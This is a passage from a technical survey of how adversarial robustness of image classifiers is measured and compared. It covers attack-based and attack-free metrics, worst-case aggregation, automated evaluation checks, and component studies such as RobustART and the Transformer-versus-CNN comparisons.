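| Certified radius | Distance within which a proof holds | Higher | Weights, or many predictions on noisy copies |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Estimated safe distance | Higher | Gradients |

### Measures that rely on an attack

Let dᵢ be the smallest distance at which an attack fooled the model on image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model was wrong from the start. For N images, robust accuracy is

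RA(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ > ε) / N.

This assumes that the attack was strong and that the chosen ε is the one that matters. *Adversarial Frontiers* recalculated AutoAttack rankings at ten values of ε. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defenses moved by at least five ranks. Some movement is inevitable because a ranking at a tiny ε is almost a ranking by clean accuracy, but robustness curves can also cross at values of ε well above the standard budget.

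Attack success rate often has a different denominator from robust accuracy, so subtracting it from one doesn't always give robust accuracy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images the model classified correctly before the attack. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 by 34.01 points, from 82.52% to 48.51%, so its success rate on this definition is 41.2%. One minus that is 58.8%, about ten points above the model's robust accuracy. Tang and colleagues report one minus the success rate as "adversarial robustness", so a reader has to check the denominator before comparing their figures with a leaderboard.

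The median smallest perturbation is

median(d₁, d₂, …, d_N),

which is the ε at which robust accuracy falls to about 50%. It avoids choosing an ε in advance, but it too describes only one point on the curve. Suppose model C has distances of 0, 1, 8, 9 and 9 on five images, and model D has 7 on all five. C has the higher median, 8 against 7. At ε = 6, however, D keeps every image and C keeps three. The median is also undefined when the attack fails on more than half the images, and *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) leaves out the curve in that case. Cinà and colleagues list the mix of success rates and medians among the reasons why papers on attacks are hard to compare. A harness that stores every dᵢ can report both.

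For several attacks, let cᵢₐ be 1 if the model is right on image i after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The worst-case accuracy is

WC = (1/N) · Σᵢ minₐ cᵢₐ.

A benchmark combines scores by taking the minimum over attacks for each image, then averaging over images. This assumes that the attacker can try every attack on an image and keep the one that works. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, calls this procedure attack bundling and discusses attackers who can't try every attack, for example because a service bans accounts that probe it. An attacker with a copy of the model can test the attacks offline first.

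If a defense adds random noise to every prediction, the best of many adversarial images may have fooled the model by luck and may fail on the next call. The harness should therefore choose the image by its average result over several calls and score it on new calls.

### Measures that need no attack

Mean corruption error, the measure in EasyRobust's comparison of re-implemented methods, covers 15 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths. Let E(c, s) be the model's error rate for corruption c at strength s, and let E₀(c, s) be the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Then

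CE(c) = Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E₀(c, s), and mCE is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions.

The corruptions don't depend on the model, so no attack can fail and gradient masking has no effect. Dividing by AlexNet's error gives the corruptions unequal weight. Cutting a model's error by eight points improves its corruption error (CE) by 10 points where AlexNet's error is 80%, and by 20 points where it is 40%. One minus the mean CE (mCE) is therefore not an accuracy. The score is also misleading when the training data included the same kinds of corruption. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns against training on such tests for this reason.

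Corruption error measures average behaviour, so model rankings based on it can differ greatly from rankings under adversarial attack. Tang and colleagues found that ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network, was the most robust on corrupted ImageNet images, but the five best models under AutoAttack were all transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

A certified radius R(x) is the largest distance for which a proof shows that no perturbation changes the correct answer. One common method, randomized smoothing, classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise and answers with the most frequent class. For the ℓ2 distance,

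R(x) = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower confidence limit on the winning class's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, and the original network gets no guarantee.

The query budget limits this measure. If σ = 0.25 and the network classifies all 100 noisy copies of an image correctly, the lower bound on p at 99.9% confidence is 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.375. No image can then reach the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, however good the network is. With 1,000 copies, the maximum radius rises to about 0.62. A low certified score can therefore result from a small query budget or a loose proof. Certified scores are valid only if the proof software is correct, and they cover only the images tested.

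An attack-free estimate tries to predict the safe distance from the model's behaviour close to x. Let z_y − z_j be the gap between the correct logit and the logit of a wrong class j, and let L_j be the fastest rate at which this gap can change near x, which is its local Lipschitz constant. The model's answer cannot change within a distance of

r(x) = minⱼ (z_y(x) − z_j(x)) / L_j,

provided that L_j is valid over the whole neighbourhood. Proving a value for L_j is expensive in a large network, so a program may sample gradients near x and take the steepest. That makes the estimate too optimistic. If the gap is 2 and the steepest sampled slope is 4, the estimate is 0.5, but a slope of 8 between the samples would cut the safe distance to 0.25. Gradient masking makes it worse. A layer that rounds its input to a few levels has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the estimated safe distance becomes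 enormous, although the answer can still change at the next jump.

### Ten images and two attacks

The order of averaging can reverse a comparison. Suppose a harness tests models A and B on ten images with two attacks from the same threat model.

| Images | A, attack 1 | A, attack 2 | B, attack 1 | B, attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| 3–5 | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
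| 6 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 7–10 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

There are three ways to turn these results into one score per model.

| Score | A (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the two attacks | 60 | 50 |
| Lowest accuracy under a single attack | 60 | 50 |
| Worst case per image | 20 | 50 |

Model A classifies six of the ten images correctly under each attack, but only images 1 and 2 under both. If the attacker picks the more effective attack for each image, A's accuracy is 20% and B's is 50%. Reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack doesn't correct the ranking, because A still scores higher than B.

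Goodfellow shows how far the strongest single attack's error rate can fall below the per-image worst case. If n attacks each fool the model on a different one of n images, each attack has an error rate of 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, but together they fool the model on every image. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the per-image worst case. For the k-WTA model in Croce and Hein's tests, the difference was about two points.

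The overall accuracy under each attack isn't enough to calculate the per-image worst case. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, the worst-case accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how much the two sets of correctly classified images overlap. A harness must therefore store its results per image.

### Averages over different threat models

In the example, both attacks had the same budget and distance measure, so the worst case answers a clear question. Averages are harder to interpret when the threat models differ. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) defines two risks for n sets of allowed perturbations S₁, …, Sₙ:

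R_avg = (1/n) · Σᵢ R(Sᵢ) and R_max = R(S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ).

R_avg is the mean error over the sets, and R_max is the error when the attacker may use any of them. According to the paper, the average is less suitable for security because an attacker doesn't choose an attack at random. DEEPSEC's averages over attacks had this flaw.

The average also depends on which threat models are in the list and on the ε for each. *Adversarial Frontiers* scores each defense by the area under its robustness curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary defense that matches the best model in the pool on every image. Two of its CIFAR-10 models, one trained against ℓ1 attacks and one against ℓ∞ attacks, have these scores:

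| Distance | Trained on ℓ1 (%) | Trained on ℓ∞ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 63.4 | 36.0 |
| ℓ1 | 81.9 | 25.5 |
| ℓ2 | 73.9 | 54.2 |
| ℓ∞ | 43.3 | 87.7 |
| Average of all four | 65.6 | 50.9 |
| Average of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ only | 58.6 | 71.0 |

The winner depends on whether the average includes ℓ0 and ℓ1, and neither choice is more correct. Carlini and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare an ℓ∞ defense with an ℓ0 defense.

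Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, 2,880 evaluations in all. They tried to make the averages fairer by dividing each accuracy by the best accuracy known for that attack. A model with 10% accuracy where the best is 20% gets 50 points, and one with 50% where the best is 60% gets 83. This corrects for the difficulty of each attack, but the choice of attacks still determines how much each kind counts toward the average.

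Worst-case scores also have a weakness, because one very strong attack can determine the result. All 16 models fell below random guessing in Dai and colleagues' worst case, and scores that low are little help in telling which model is better. An average makes sense if the frequency of each kind of perturbation is known, as it may be for weather. Otherwise it is safer to report one worst-case score for each threat model.

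### Checks that run by themselves

Some results are impossible if the attack works properly, so a harness can search for them automatically. Carlini and colleagues describe most of the following checks, which take little compute when run on stored results.

**Accuracy must not rise with ε.** Every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 4/255. The harness should compare individual images, because the average can hide an error. Suppose an attack fools a model on images 1–3 of ten at 2/255 and on images 4–7 at 4/255. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, as expected, but images 1–3 wrongly count as robust again. The harness should raise a warning and count any image fooled at a smaller ε as fooled at the larger one, which lowers the accuracy at 4/255 to 30%.

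**An attack with no limit on ε should always succeed.** If it fails, it got stuck, as with the last of Pintor and colleagues' indicators. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is enough for a weaker version of the test, because every image can become the same grey square, and no model can then beat random guessing on a test set with classes of equal size. The one exception is a network that gives the same answer for every input, like the smallest networks of Mądry and colleagues, which can't be fooled on images of the class it always predicts. Such a network is useless as a classifier, so a warning is still appropriate.

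**The harness should warn of possible gradient masking.** A gradient-based attack has more information than a gradient-free attack, which uses only the model's outputs, so it should almost always do better. The harness can count the images that only the gradient-free attack fools. A large count suggests masking, as in the unstable TRADES networks of Li and colleagues. It also suggests masking if a one-step attack beats PGD, or if random noise produces adversarial examples that PGD missed. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 random samples per image for the noise test.

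**Doubling the number of steps should change little.** If accuracy drops noticeably, the attack stopped too soon.

A new robustness measure should be tested on deliberately broken models, as Carlini and colleagues advise for new attacks. An undefended network should score close to zero at the usual perturbation budgets. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 should not change its score. If the score rises, the measure is reacting to gradient masking.

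Carlini and colleagues stress that their list of checks is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that an evaluation still needs adaptive attacks designed for the defense being tested.

### Auto-ART

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents an open-source program that automates much of this work. The April 2026 release has more than 50 attacks and 28 defense modules. The program screens a model with fast diagnostics, attacks it under several distance measures, and produces a report that maps the results to regulations such as the EU AI Act.

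The screening includes an attack-free estimate called the Robustness Diagnostic Index, or RDI. The program takes the network's internal representation of each image just before the final layer, and calculates the mean distance between the centres of different classes (d_inter) and the mean distance of images from their own class centre (d_intra). Then

RDI = (d_inter − d_intra) / d_inter,

cut off at 0 and 1, with a tiny constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero. The formula contains no perturbation. It rewards a network that separates clean images well, on the assumption that such a network also resists attacks.

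Talluri tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. RDI and AutoAttack ranked 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order, and the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, where 1 is perfect agreement) averaged 0.82 over five seeds. All ten models come from a leaderboard of robust networks, and Talluri chose the RDI thresholds on the same ten, so the result doesn't show that RDI would expose an undefended network with neat classes. The reported speed-up of about 30 times is also uncertain, because Talluri gives AutoAttack's runtime as about 360 GPU-seconds per model in the text but 5,420 seconds for the largest network in the runtime table, which would make screening about 360 times faster.

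A second diagnostic, FOSC, is used to detect gradient masking. It is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input, and a value above 0.1 raises a warning. Talluri reports that it detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients (92%), but the threshold was tuned to reach that rate on the same 12 configurations, and the figure doesn't include false alarms. The test would also miss the failure that Croce and Hein described, in which the gradient of an overconfident model shrinks to zero, because FOSC would then be near zero and the model would pass. Auto-ART also compares gradient-based with gradient-free attacks and measures sensitivity to noise, and its combined rule requires two of the three warnings.

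The program then attacks the same ten models under several threat models. On average, a model's mean accuracy across the threat models was 12.3 points below its ℓ∞ accuracy, and its lowest accuracy under any one threat model was 23.5 points below. The gap between the average and the worst case is therefore 11.2 points, which the paper's abstract incorrectly gives as 23.5. The worst-case accuracy could be lower still if an image counted as correct only when the model classified it correctly under every threat model.

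Auto-ART's overall "Security Score" brings back the problem with averages. It is

S = 0.4 · clean accuracy + 0.4 · (1 − mean attack success rate) + 0.2 · certified accuracy.

A model with 90% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy would score 0.52 when tested against one attack that succeeds 60% of the time. Adding three weak attacks that each succeed 10% of the time would raise the score to 0.67, although the model hasn't changed.

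Talluri also borrows the name "competitiveness ratio" from Dai and colleagues for a different quantity, a model's mean accuracy over the threat models divided by its best accuracy under any one of them. A model with 10% accuracy under every threat model therefore gets the maximum score of 1. Because one name can refer to different measures, a harness should log each measure's definition and version along with its name.

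### A benchmark that also scores uncertainty

A new measure can also change what counts as a good result. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) studies selective classification, in which the model gives each image an uncertainty score and the system rejects images that score above a threshold. For this to work under attack, the model must be less confident about its wrong answers than about its right ones, which robust accuracy doesn't measure because it ignores confidence.

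The paper's main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve. Coverage is the share of images the model answers, and generalized risk is the share of all images that it both answers and gets wrong. The area equals the probability that, for two images drawn at random, the model gets the first one wrong and is more confident about it than about the second. Lower is better, and the paper reports the value multiplied by 100. For each image, the harness needs to store whether the answer was right and how uncertain the model was.

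The benchmark compares seven training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two architectures, four kinds of data augmentation and three seeds. CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10 alone requires 84 trained networks. The table shows four of the methods in that setting, averaged over the augmentations. Accuracy and AUGRC are each the mean of their values on clean data and under AutoAttack.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC |
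|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 68.05 | 7.85 |
| IKL-AT (a refined version of the TRADES penalty) | 69.90 | 8.00 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 70.29 | 7.68 |
| EV-AT (the paper's own method) | 71.84 | 6.52 |

IKL-AT is more accurate than PGD training, but its AUGRC is slightly worse, by 0.15 on average. Sournac and colleagues take this as a sign that robustness gains don't reliably improve uncertainty. However, the difference depends on the augmentation, and IKL-AT has the better AUGRC with two of the four and the worse AUGRC with the other two.

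The results on attacked images alone support their claim better. AUGRC combines accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty ranking. Even a model that ranks all its errors as its most uncertain predictions can't score below half the square of its error rate. With the basic augmentation, PGD training has 51.63% accuracy under AutoAttack, so its floor is about 11.7, and it scored 12.32. IKL-AT has 56.18% accuracy, a floor of 9.6 and a score of 11.27. IKL-AT scores lower because it makes fewer errors, but it is 1.7 above its floor while PGD training is only 0.6 above, so IKL-AT is worse at recognising the errors it does make.

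EV-AT trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class and to keep that evidence stable under attack. The fairest comparison is with IKL-AT, which uses the same learning rate, schedule and weight perturbation (training the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights). Plain PGD training used a lower learning rate, a different schedule and no weight perturbation, so EV-AT's lead over it has several possible causes. Without weight perturbation, EV-AT's accuracy fell from 71.51% to 68.46% in a test with one augmentation.

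The accuracy column is itself an average over two threat models, no attack and ε = 8/255. With the basic augmentation, EV-AT averages 71.77% and IKL-AT 70.61%. EV-AT's average is higher because of its clean accuracy, which is 88.16% against 85.04% for IKL-AT. Under AutoAttack alone, IKL-AT scores higher, with 56.18% against 55.38%.

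## What has varying one component at a time shown?

The simplest way to use a harness is to start from a baseline, change one component, record the score, and restore the baseline before changing the next component. This one-factor-at-a-time design takes eight training runs for seven components with two settings each. A factorial design, which trains every combination of settings, takes 2⁷ = 128 runs. The one-factor-at-a-time design tests each component only with all the others at their baseline settings, so it can't detect an interaction, where the effect of one component depends on the setting of another.

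### A two-by-two table

The results of Pang and colleagues include every combination of two activation functions and two architectures. The table gives accuracy under PGD-10 after PGD training on CIFAR-10.

| Network | ReLU (%) | Softplus (%) | Effect of Softplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.58 | 54.30 | +0.72 |
| WRN-34-10 | 56.60 | 56.44 | −0.16 |
| Effect of the larger network (points) | +3.02 | +2.14 | |

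The main effect of a component is its effect averaged over the settings of the other components. For Softplus it is (0.72 − 0.16)/2 = +0.28 points, and for the larger network it is (3.02 + 2.14)/2 = +2.58. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of Softplus:

(56.44 − 56.60) − (54.30 − 53.58) = −0.88.

The main effect of +0.28 does not describe either network. Testing only ResNet-18 would lead a researcher to recommend Softplus, while testing only WRN-34-10 would not.

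These gaps are less than one point, so they may be noise. Pang and colleagues report repeated runs only for their retrained TRADES models on WRN-34-10, where the standard deviation over five seeds under AutoAttack was 0.10 points at ε = 8/255 and 0.24 at ε = 0.031. An interaction combines four runs, so its standard deviation is twice that of a single run. If the standard deviation for PGD training is also 0.24, the interaction's is 0.48, and −0.88 is less than two standard deviations from zero.

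The TRADES results make chance a less likely explanation. With ε = 8/255 and batch normalization in eval mode, Softplus added 1.45 points under AutoAttack on ResNet-18 but only 0.08 on WRN-34-10. Pang and colleagues conclude that small networks benefit more from a smooth activation function, which is consistent with their results from both training methods. It is still unclear whether Softplus helps or hurts the large network. After PGD training, it lowered the accuracy of WRN-34-10 by 0.16 points under PGD-10 but raised it by 0.51 under AutoAttack.

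Some interactions are far too large to be noise. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with every combination of three kinds of data augmentation: RandAug, which applies random distortions; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another. They used ordinary training and then attacked the networks with up to four textured patches, together covering at most 10% of the image.

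| Other augmentation | Accuracy without CutMix (%) | Accuracy with CutMix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 49.1 |
| RandAug | 24.3 | 52.4 |
| MixUp | 31.5 | 39.8 |
| RandAug and MixUp | 31.7 | 48.6 |

Varying one component at a time would have produced only four of these eight numbers, the baseline and the three single changes. On its own, RandAug adds 4.6 points, MixUp 11.8 and CutMix 29.4. If these gains added up, all three together would give 65.5%, but the measured accuracy is 48.6%. MixUp helps when CutMix is absent, but when CutMix is present it lowers accuracy by 9.3 points without RandAug and 3.8 with it. Averaged over all the combinations, MixUp's main effect is only +1.5 points because its large gains without CutMix and large losses with it mostly cancel.

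### When "everything else" cannot stay fixed

A weight decay that suits ReLU may not suit its replacements, as Pang and colleagues found when they compared eight activation functions on ResNet-18.

| Activation function | Weight decay | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.80 | 54.30 |
| ReLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.52 | 53.58 |
| Leaky ReLU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 82.11 | 53.25 |
| GELU | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 80.42 | 52.21 |
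| ELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 82.17 | 52.08 |
| CELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 81.37 | 51.37 |
| SELU | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 78.88 | 49.53 |
| Tanh | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.13 | 49.12 |

The last four functions did much worse with the default weight decay, so Pang and colleagues trained them with a tenth of that value. Weight decay is therefore a confounder, since smaller values had made ReLU networks less robust.

Pang and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 models do better with activation functions that never return a negative number. However, the four functions trained with the smaller weight decay all rank below the four trained with the larger one, so their lower scores could be due to either the negative outputs or the weight decay. Leaky ReLU and GELU provide cleaner evidence because they can also return negative numbers but were trained with the same weight decay as ReLU. They scored 0.33 and 1.37 points lower than ReLU.

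The optimizer comparison has a similar weakness. Adam adapts each weight's step size to the history of its gradients, and AdamW is a version that applies weight decay separately. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network | SGD with momentum (%) | Adam (%) | AdamW (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 48.51 | 44.04 | 42.39 |
| WRN-34-10 | 52.19 | 46.52 | 45.79 |

SGD started from a learning rate of 0.1, the usual value for this kind of training. Adam and AdamW both started from 0.0001, the only value reported for them, and used the same schedule, with two sudden drops in learning rate. Adam did worse than SGD with this learning rate and schedule, and Pang and colleagues limit their conclusion to that schedule. In 2026, Yan and colleagues used a different recipe and found AdamW only 1.64 points behind SGD on the best WRN-34-10 checkpoints.

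### RobustART

Tang and colleagues built RobustART to compare components on ImageNet at a much larger scale. They trained 49 architectures for 100 epochs each, with the same learning rate schedule, data augmentation, label smoothing and batch size. The architectures were convolutional neural networks (CNNs), Transformers, and MLP-Mixers, which cut an image into patches as Transformers do but use fully connected layers to combine them.

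Tang and colleagues then tested the networks against nine adversarial attacks, natural noise such as blur and bad weather, and "system noise", which comes from the software that prepares the images. Transformers were the most robust under adversarial attack, followed by MLP-Mixers and then CNNs. Under natural and system noise, CNNs were the most robust, followed by Transformers and then MLP-Mixers. The Swin Transformer, which limits attention to small windows of the image, behaved more like a CNN, so a network's group only roughly predicts its robustness.

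The adversarial ranking covers networks without adversarial training, which have almost no robustness at the usual budgets. At the smallest budgets (0.5/255 for ℓ∞), ViT-B/16, a standard Transformer, withstood every attack on 22.3% of the images it had classified correctly. At the middle budgets (2/255 for ℓ∞), it did so on only 0.06%. The order also changed with the attack and its budget. Under PGD, DeiT, another Transformer, was more robust than the CNN ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but less robust at 2/255. ViT was more robust than ResNet under AutoAttack but less robust under FGSM.

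"Aligned" training also has an important exception, which is the optimizer and its settings. The CNNs used SGD with a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, while the Transformers and MLP-Mixers used AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05 and a much smaller learning rate, because Transformers fail to train with SGD. RobustART's own results show that the choice of optimizer affects robustness. Replacing SGD with AdamW raised the PGD accuracy of MobileNetV3, a small CNN for phones, from 11.4% to 21.6%, but made ResNets and RegNets less robust in most tests.

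### Eleven techniques and a reversed ranking

In a separate experiment, Tang and colleagues switched eleven training techniques on and off, one at a time, on a few architectures each. Testing every combination would have required 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions of each architecture, or about 100,000 networks for all 49. The benchmark they ran used the equivalent of about 20 years of computing time on a single graphics processor.

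Pre-training had one of the largest interactions. Tang and colleagues trained two networks on ImageNet-21K, which is about eleven times the size of the standard ImageNet training set, and then on the standard set. The table gives robustness to image corruptions as 100 minus the mean corruption error, so higher is better.

| Network | Standard ImageNet only | With ImageNet-21K first |
|---|---|---|
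| ResNet-50 | 41.4 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 29.9 | 50.2 |

Pre-training raised the CNN's score by 1.3 points and the Transformer's by 20.3, which reversed their ranking. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also raised the ViT's score to 40.5. The finding that CNNs resist natural noise better therefore holds for RobustART's baseline recipe but can fail when the recipe changes.

Adversarial training also interacted with the architecture. It lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 57.8%, but ViT-B/16's only from 66.6% to 60.1%. When Tang and colleagues combined standard PGD training with the heavy augmentation that usually suits Transformers, the ViT did not converge. Such a failure leaves an empty cell in a factorial table, so the interaction involving that cell cannot be calculated.

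### Image decoding and resizing

Photographs are usually stored as compressed files, which software must decode into pixels and resize before a network can process them. Different programs produce slightly different pixel values. Tang and colleagues measured how much a network's accuracy varied, with no attacker involved, across combinations of three decoders (Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg) and seven resizing methods, such as bilinear and nearest-neighbour.

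Across image libraries, the standard deviation was 0.65 points for ViT-B/16 and 0.62 for an MLP-Mixer. It fell to 0.39 and 0.41, respectively, when half of the training images were adversarial. EfficientNet-B4, DenseNet-201 and ResNeXt-50, all CNNs, were among the most stable. A variation of 0.65 points is about as large as the gain from Softplus on ResNet-18, so two groups that test the same weights with different image libraries can disagree by as much as a small component effect. A harness therefore has to fix the image library along with everything else.

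### Searched networks

For RobustART, Tang and colleagues also trained three supernets, large networks whose parts can each work as a separate network, and sampled more than 1,200 of these parts. They used half of the samples to study network size. For the other half, they varied the input size, convolution kernel size, depth or internal width while holding the other factors fixed. Larger kernels and a deeper final stage were associated with higher adversarial robustness, and larger input images with lower robustness. Because the parts of a supernet share weights, these comparisons may not match the results of training each network separately.

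Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested every network in a smaller search space, NAS-Bench-201. All the networks repeat a small building block with six connections, each with one of five operations: a 1×1 convolution, a 3×3 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy, or nothing. This complete factorial design has 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct networks. Each distinct network had a separate 200-epoch run of ordinary training on each of three datasets, for a total of 19,398 trained models.

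Jung and colleagues compared 408 networks that have the same number of parameters, because each block contains two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 convolution. The networks' mean accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 20% to about 40%, so the arrangement of the layers alone can double it. In most of the 20 best networks, the two convolutions follow one another, and none has a convolution on the direct connection from the block's input to its output. The mean covers four attacks and several perturbation budgets, some as small as 0.1/255, so it can't be compared with robust accuracy at 8/255.

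The dataset also lets researchers test search methods with little compute, because it already contains the results for every network. Jung and colleagues ran a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network and keeps the improvements. They ran it once to maximize clean accuracy and once to maximize accuracy under FGSM. All the attacks in the table use ε = 1/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | APGD (%) |
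|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the dataset, separately for each column | 94.68 | 69.24 | 54.02 |
| Found by searching on clean accuracy | 94.65 | 63.95 | 18.74 |
| Found by searching on FGSM accuracy | 93.86 | 69.10 | 23.18 |

The search on FGSM came within 0.14 points of the best possible FGSM score but stayed more than 30 points below the best APGD score. Robustness to a weak attack is therefore a poor guide to which architecture best withstands a strong one. The best APGD score, 54.02%, may be too high, because Jung and colleagues ran APGD only with the cross-entropy loss, and a network could rank first among the 6,466 candidates by masking its gradients. None of the networks had adversarial training, so the dataset can't show which architectures benefit most from it.

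### Transformers against CNNs

In 2021, several groups reported that Transformers were more robust than CNNs. Bai and colleagues objected that these comparisons were unfair because they used different training settings and compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with 86 million. They instead compared ResNet-50 to DeiT-S, a Transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a clean accuracy of 76.9% and DeiT-S had 76.8%. Under AutoAttack with a tiny perturbation budget of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%, but both fell to zero at a budget of 4/255.

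Bai and colleagues then adversarially trained both networks with a single PGD step at 4/255, and tried to move parts of each recipe to the other architecture. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD.

| Network | Recipe | PGD-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Its usual recipe, with SGD and ReLU | 32.26 |
| ResNet-50 | The same with GELU | 40.27 |
| ResNet-50 | The same with AdamW | Training collapsed |
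| ResNet-50 | The same with heavy augmentation | Unstable, sometimes collapsed |
| DeiT-S | Its own recipe, with augmentation increased over ten epochs | 40.32 |
| DeiT-S | The CNN recipe, with SGD and little augmentation | 31.9 |

Switching ResNet-50 from ReLU to GELU, the activation function that Transformers normally use, raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.41% to 35.51%, matching DeiT-S at 35.50%. Bai and colleagues conclude that CNNs can be as robust as Transformers if they adopt the Transformers' training recipe. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, since only the activation function transferred successfully to the CNN. The two networks in the final comparison still had different optimizers and augmentation. The table has no result for DeiT-S with ReLU, so it isn't clear whether the Transformer depends on GELU as much as the CNN does.

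Replacing ReLU with GELU raised accuracy by nine points here, as much as the gap between the architectures. On CIFAR-10, the same replacement lowered the accuracy of Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 under PGD-10 by 1.37 points. The two experiments differ in dataset, network size, training attack and weight decay, any of which could have reversed the effect.

Bai and colleagues found the opposite of RobustART's result on natural noise. Their ResNet-50 scored 42.1 on corrupted images and their DeiT-S scored 52.0, with scores from both studies converted to the same scale. RobustART's ResNet-50 scored 41.4, close to theirs, so the disagreement comes from the Transformers. RobustART's ViT-B/16 was trained without heavy augmentation and had 66.7% clean accuracy. When Tang and colleagues retrained it with a recipe designed for Transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1% and its corruption score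 rose from 30.0 to 41.5, about the same as ResNet-50's. RobustART's "aligned" training left out this augmentation for every network, which hurt the Transformers most.

Bai and colleagues also tried to close the gap by improving ResNet-50. They tuned its learning rate schedule, optimizer and augmentation in turn, keeping the best choice at each stage, which raised its corruption score to 47.7. A ResNet-50 trained to imitate DeiT-S scored only 45.8. This is fairly good evidence that the architecture matters for robustness to natural noise, although tuning the settings in sequence could have missed a better combination.

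### Modern CNNs with adversarial training

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and newer CNNs borrow many ideas from Transformers. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), Singh, Croce and Hein compared one of these newer CNNs, ConvNeXt, with the Transformer ViT at similar sizes. They also replaced the first layer of each network, which normally cuts the image into patches, with a ConvStem, a few small convolutions. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with each row adding a change to the training recipe in the row above.

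| Recipe | ConvNeXt-T (%) | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem (%) | ViT-S (%) | ViT-S with ConvStem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.1 | 37.6 | 31.8 | 34.4 |
| + starting from an ordinary trained network | 41.6 | 42.2 | 39.1 | 44.3 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 | 47.5 | 39.2 | 44.0 |
| + 300 epochs | 48.6 | 49.5 | 44.0 | 48.1 |

Heavy augmentation added about five points to the CNN and almost nothing to the Transformer, which benefited more from longer training. With the ConvStem, the Transformer leads the CNN by 2.1 points in the second row but trails it by 3.5 in the third.

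This design adds changes one after another, so each effect holds only with the earlier changes in place. Singh and colleagues could not simply reorder them, because training ConvNeXt from random weights with heavy augmentation failed. They also checked whether their stronger training attack explained their lead over earlier work. They had trained with a two-step attack, while some earlier groups had used one step, so they repeated one run with a single step. Accuracy fell only from 47.5% to 46.4%, so the stronger attack explains little of the lead.

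The effect of a component also depends on the threat model. On ConvNeXt-T with random starting weights, adding a ConvStem gained 0.5 points against ℓ∞ attacks, 11.3 against ℓ2 attacks and 9.8 against ℓ1 attacks, although training used only ℓ∞ attacks. Among the largest models, each trained for 250 epochs with a ConvStem, ConvNeXt-B beat ViT-B under ℓ∞ (56.1% to 54.7%), but ViT-B was ahead under ℓ2 (56.3% to 49.1%) and ℓ1 (32.1% to 23.3%). Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner.

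The comparison also shows that robustness can vary widely among CNNs. In the same test, the ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues scored 35.5%, while the best small ConvNeXt, with only slightly more parameters, scored 50.2%. This gap of almost 15 points is far larger than any gap between ConvNeXt and ViT in the table above, though the two CNNs used different training recipes. A wider survey, *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), covers 55 ImageNet models from both families and groups them by four kinds of training, including adversarial training and large-scale pre-training. It reports full robustness curves, so it does not rank the families at a single ε.

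### Fine-tuning forty networks

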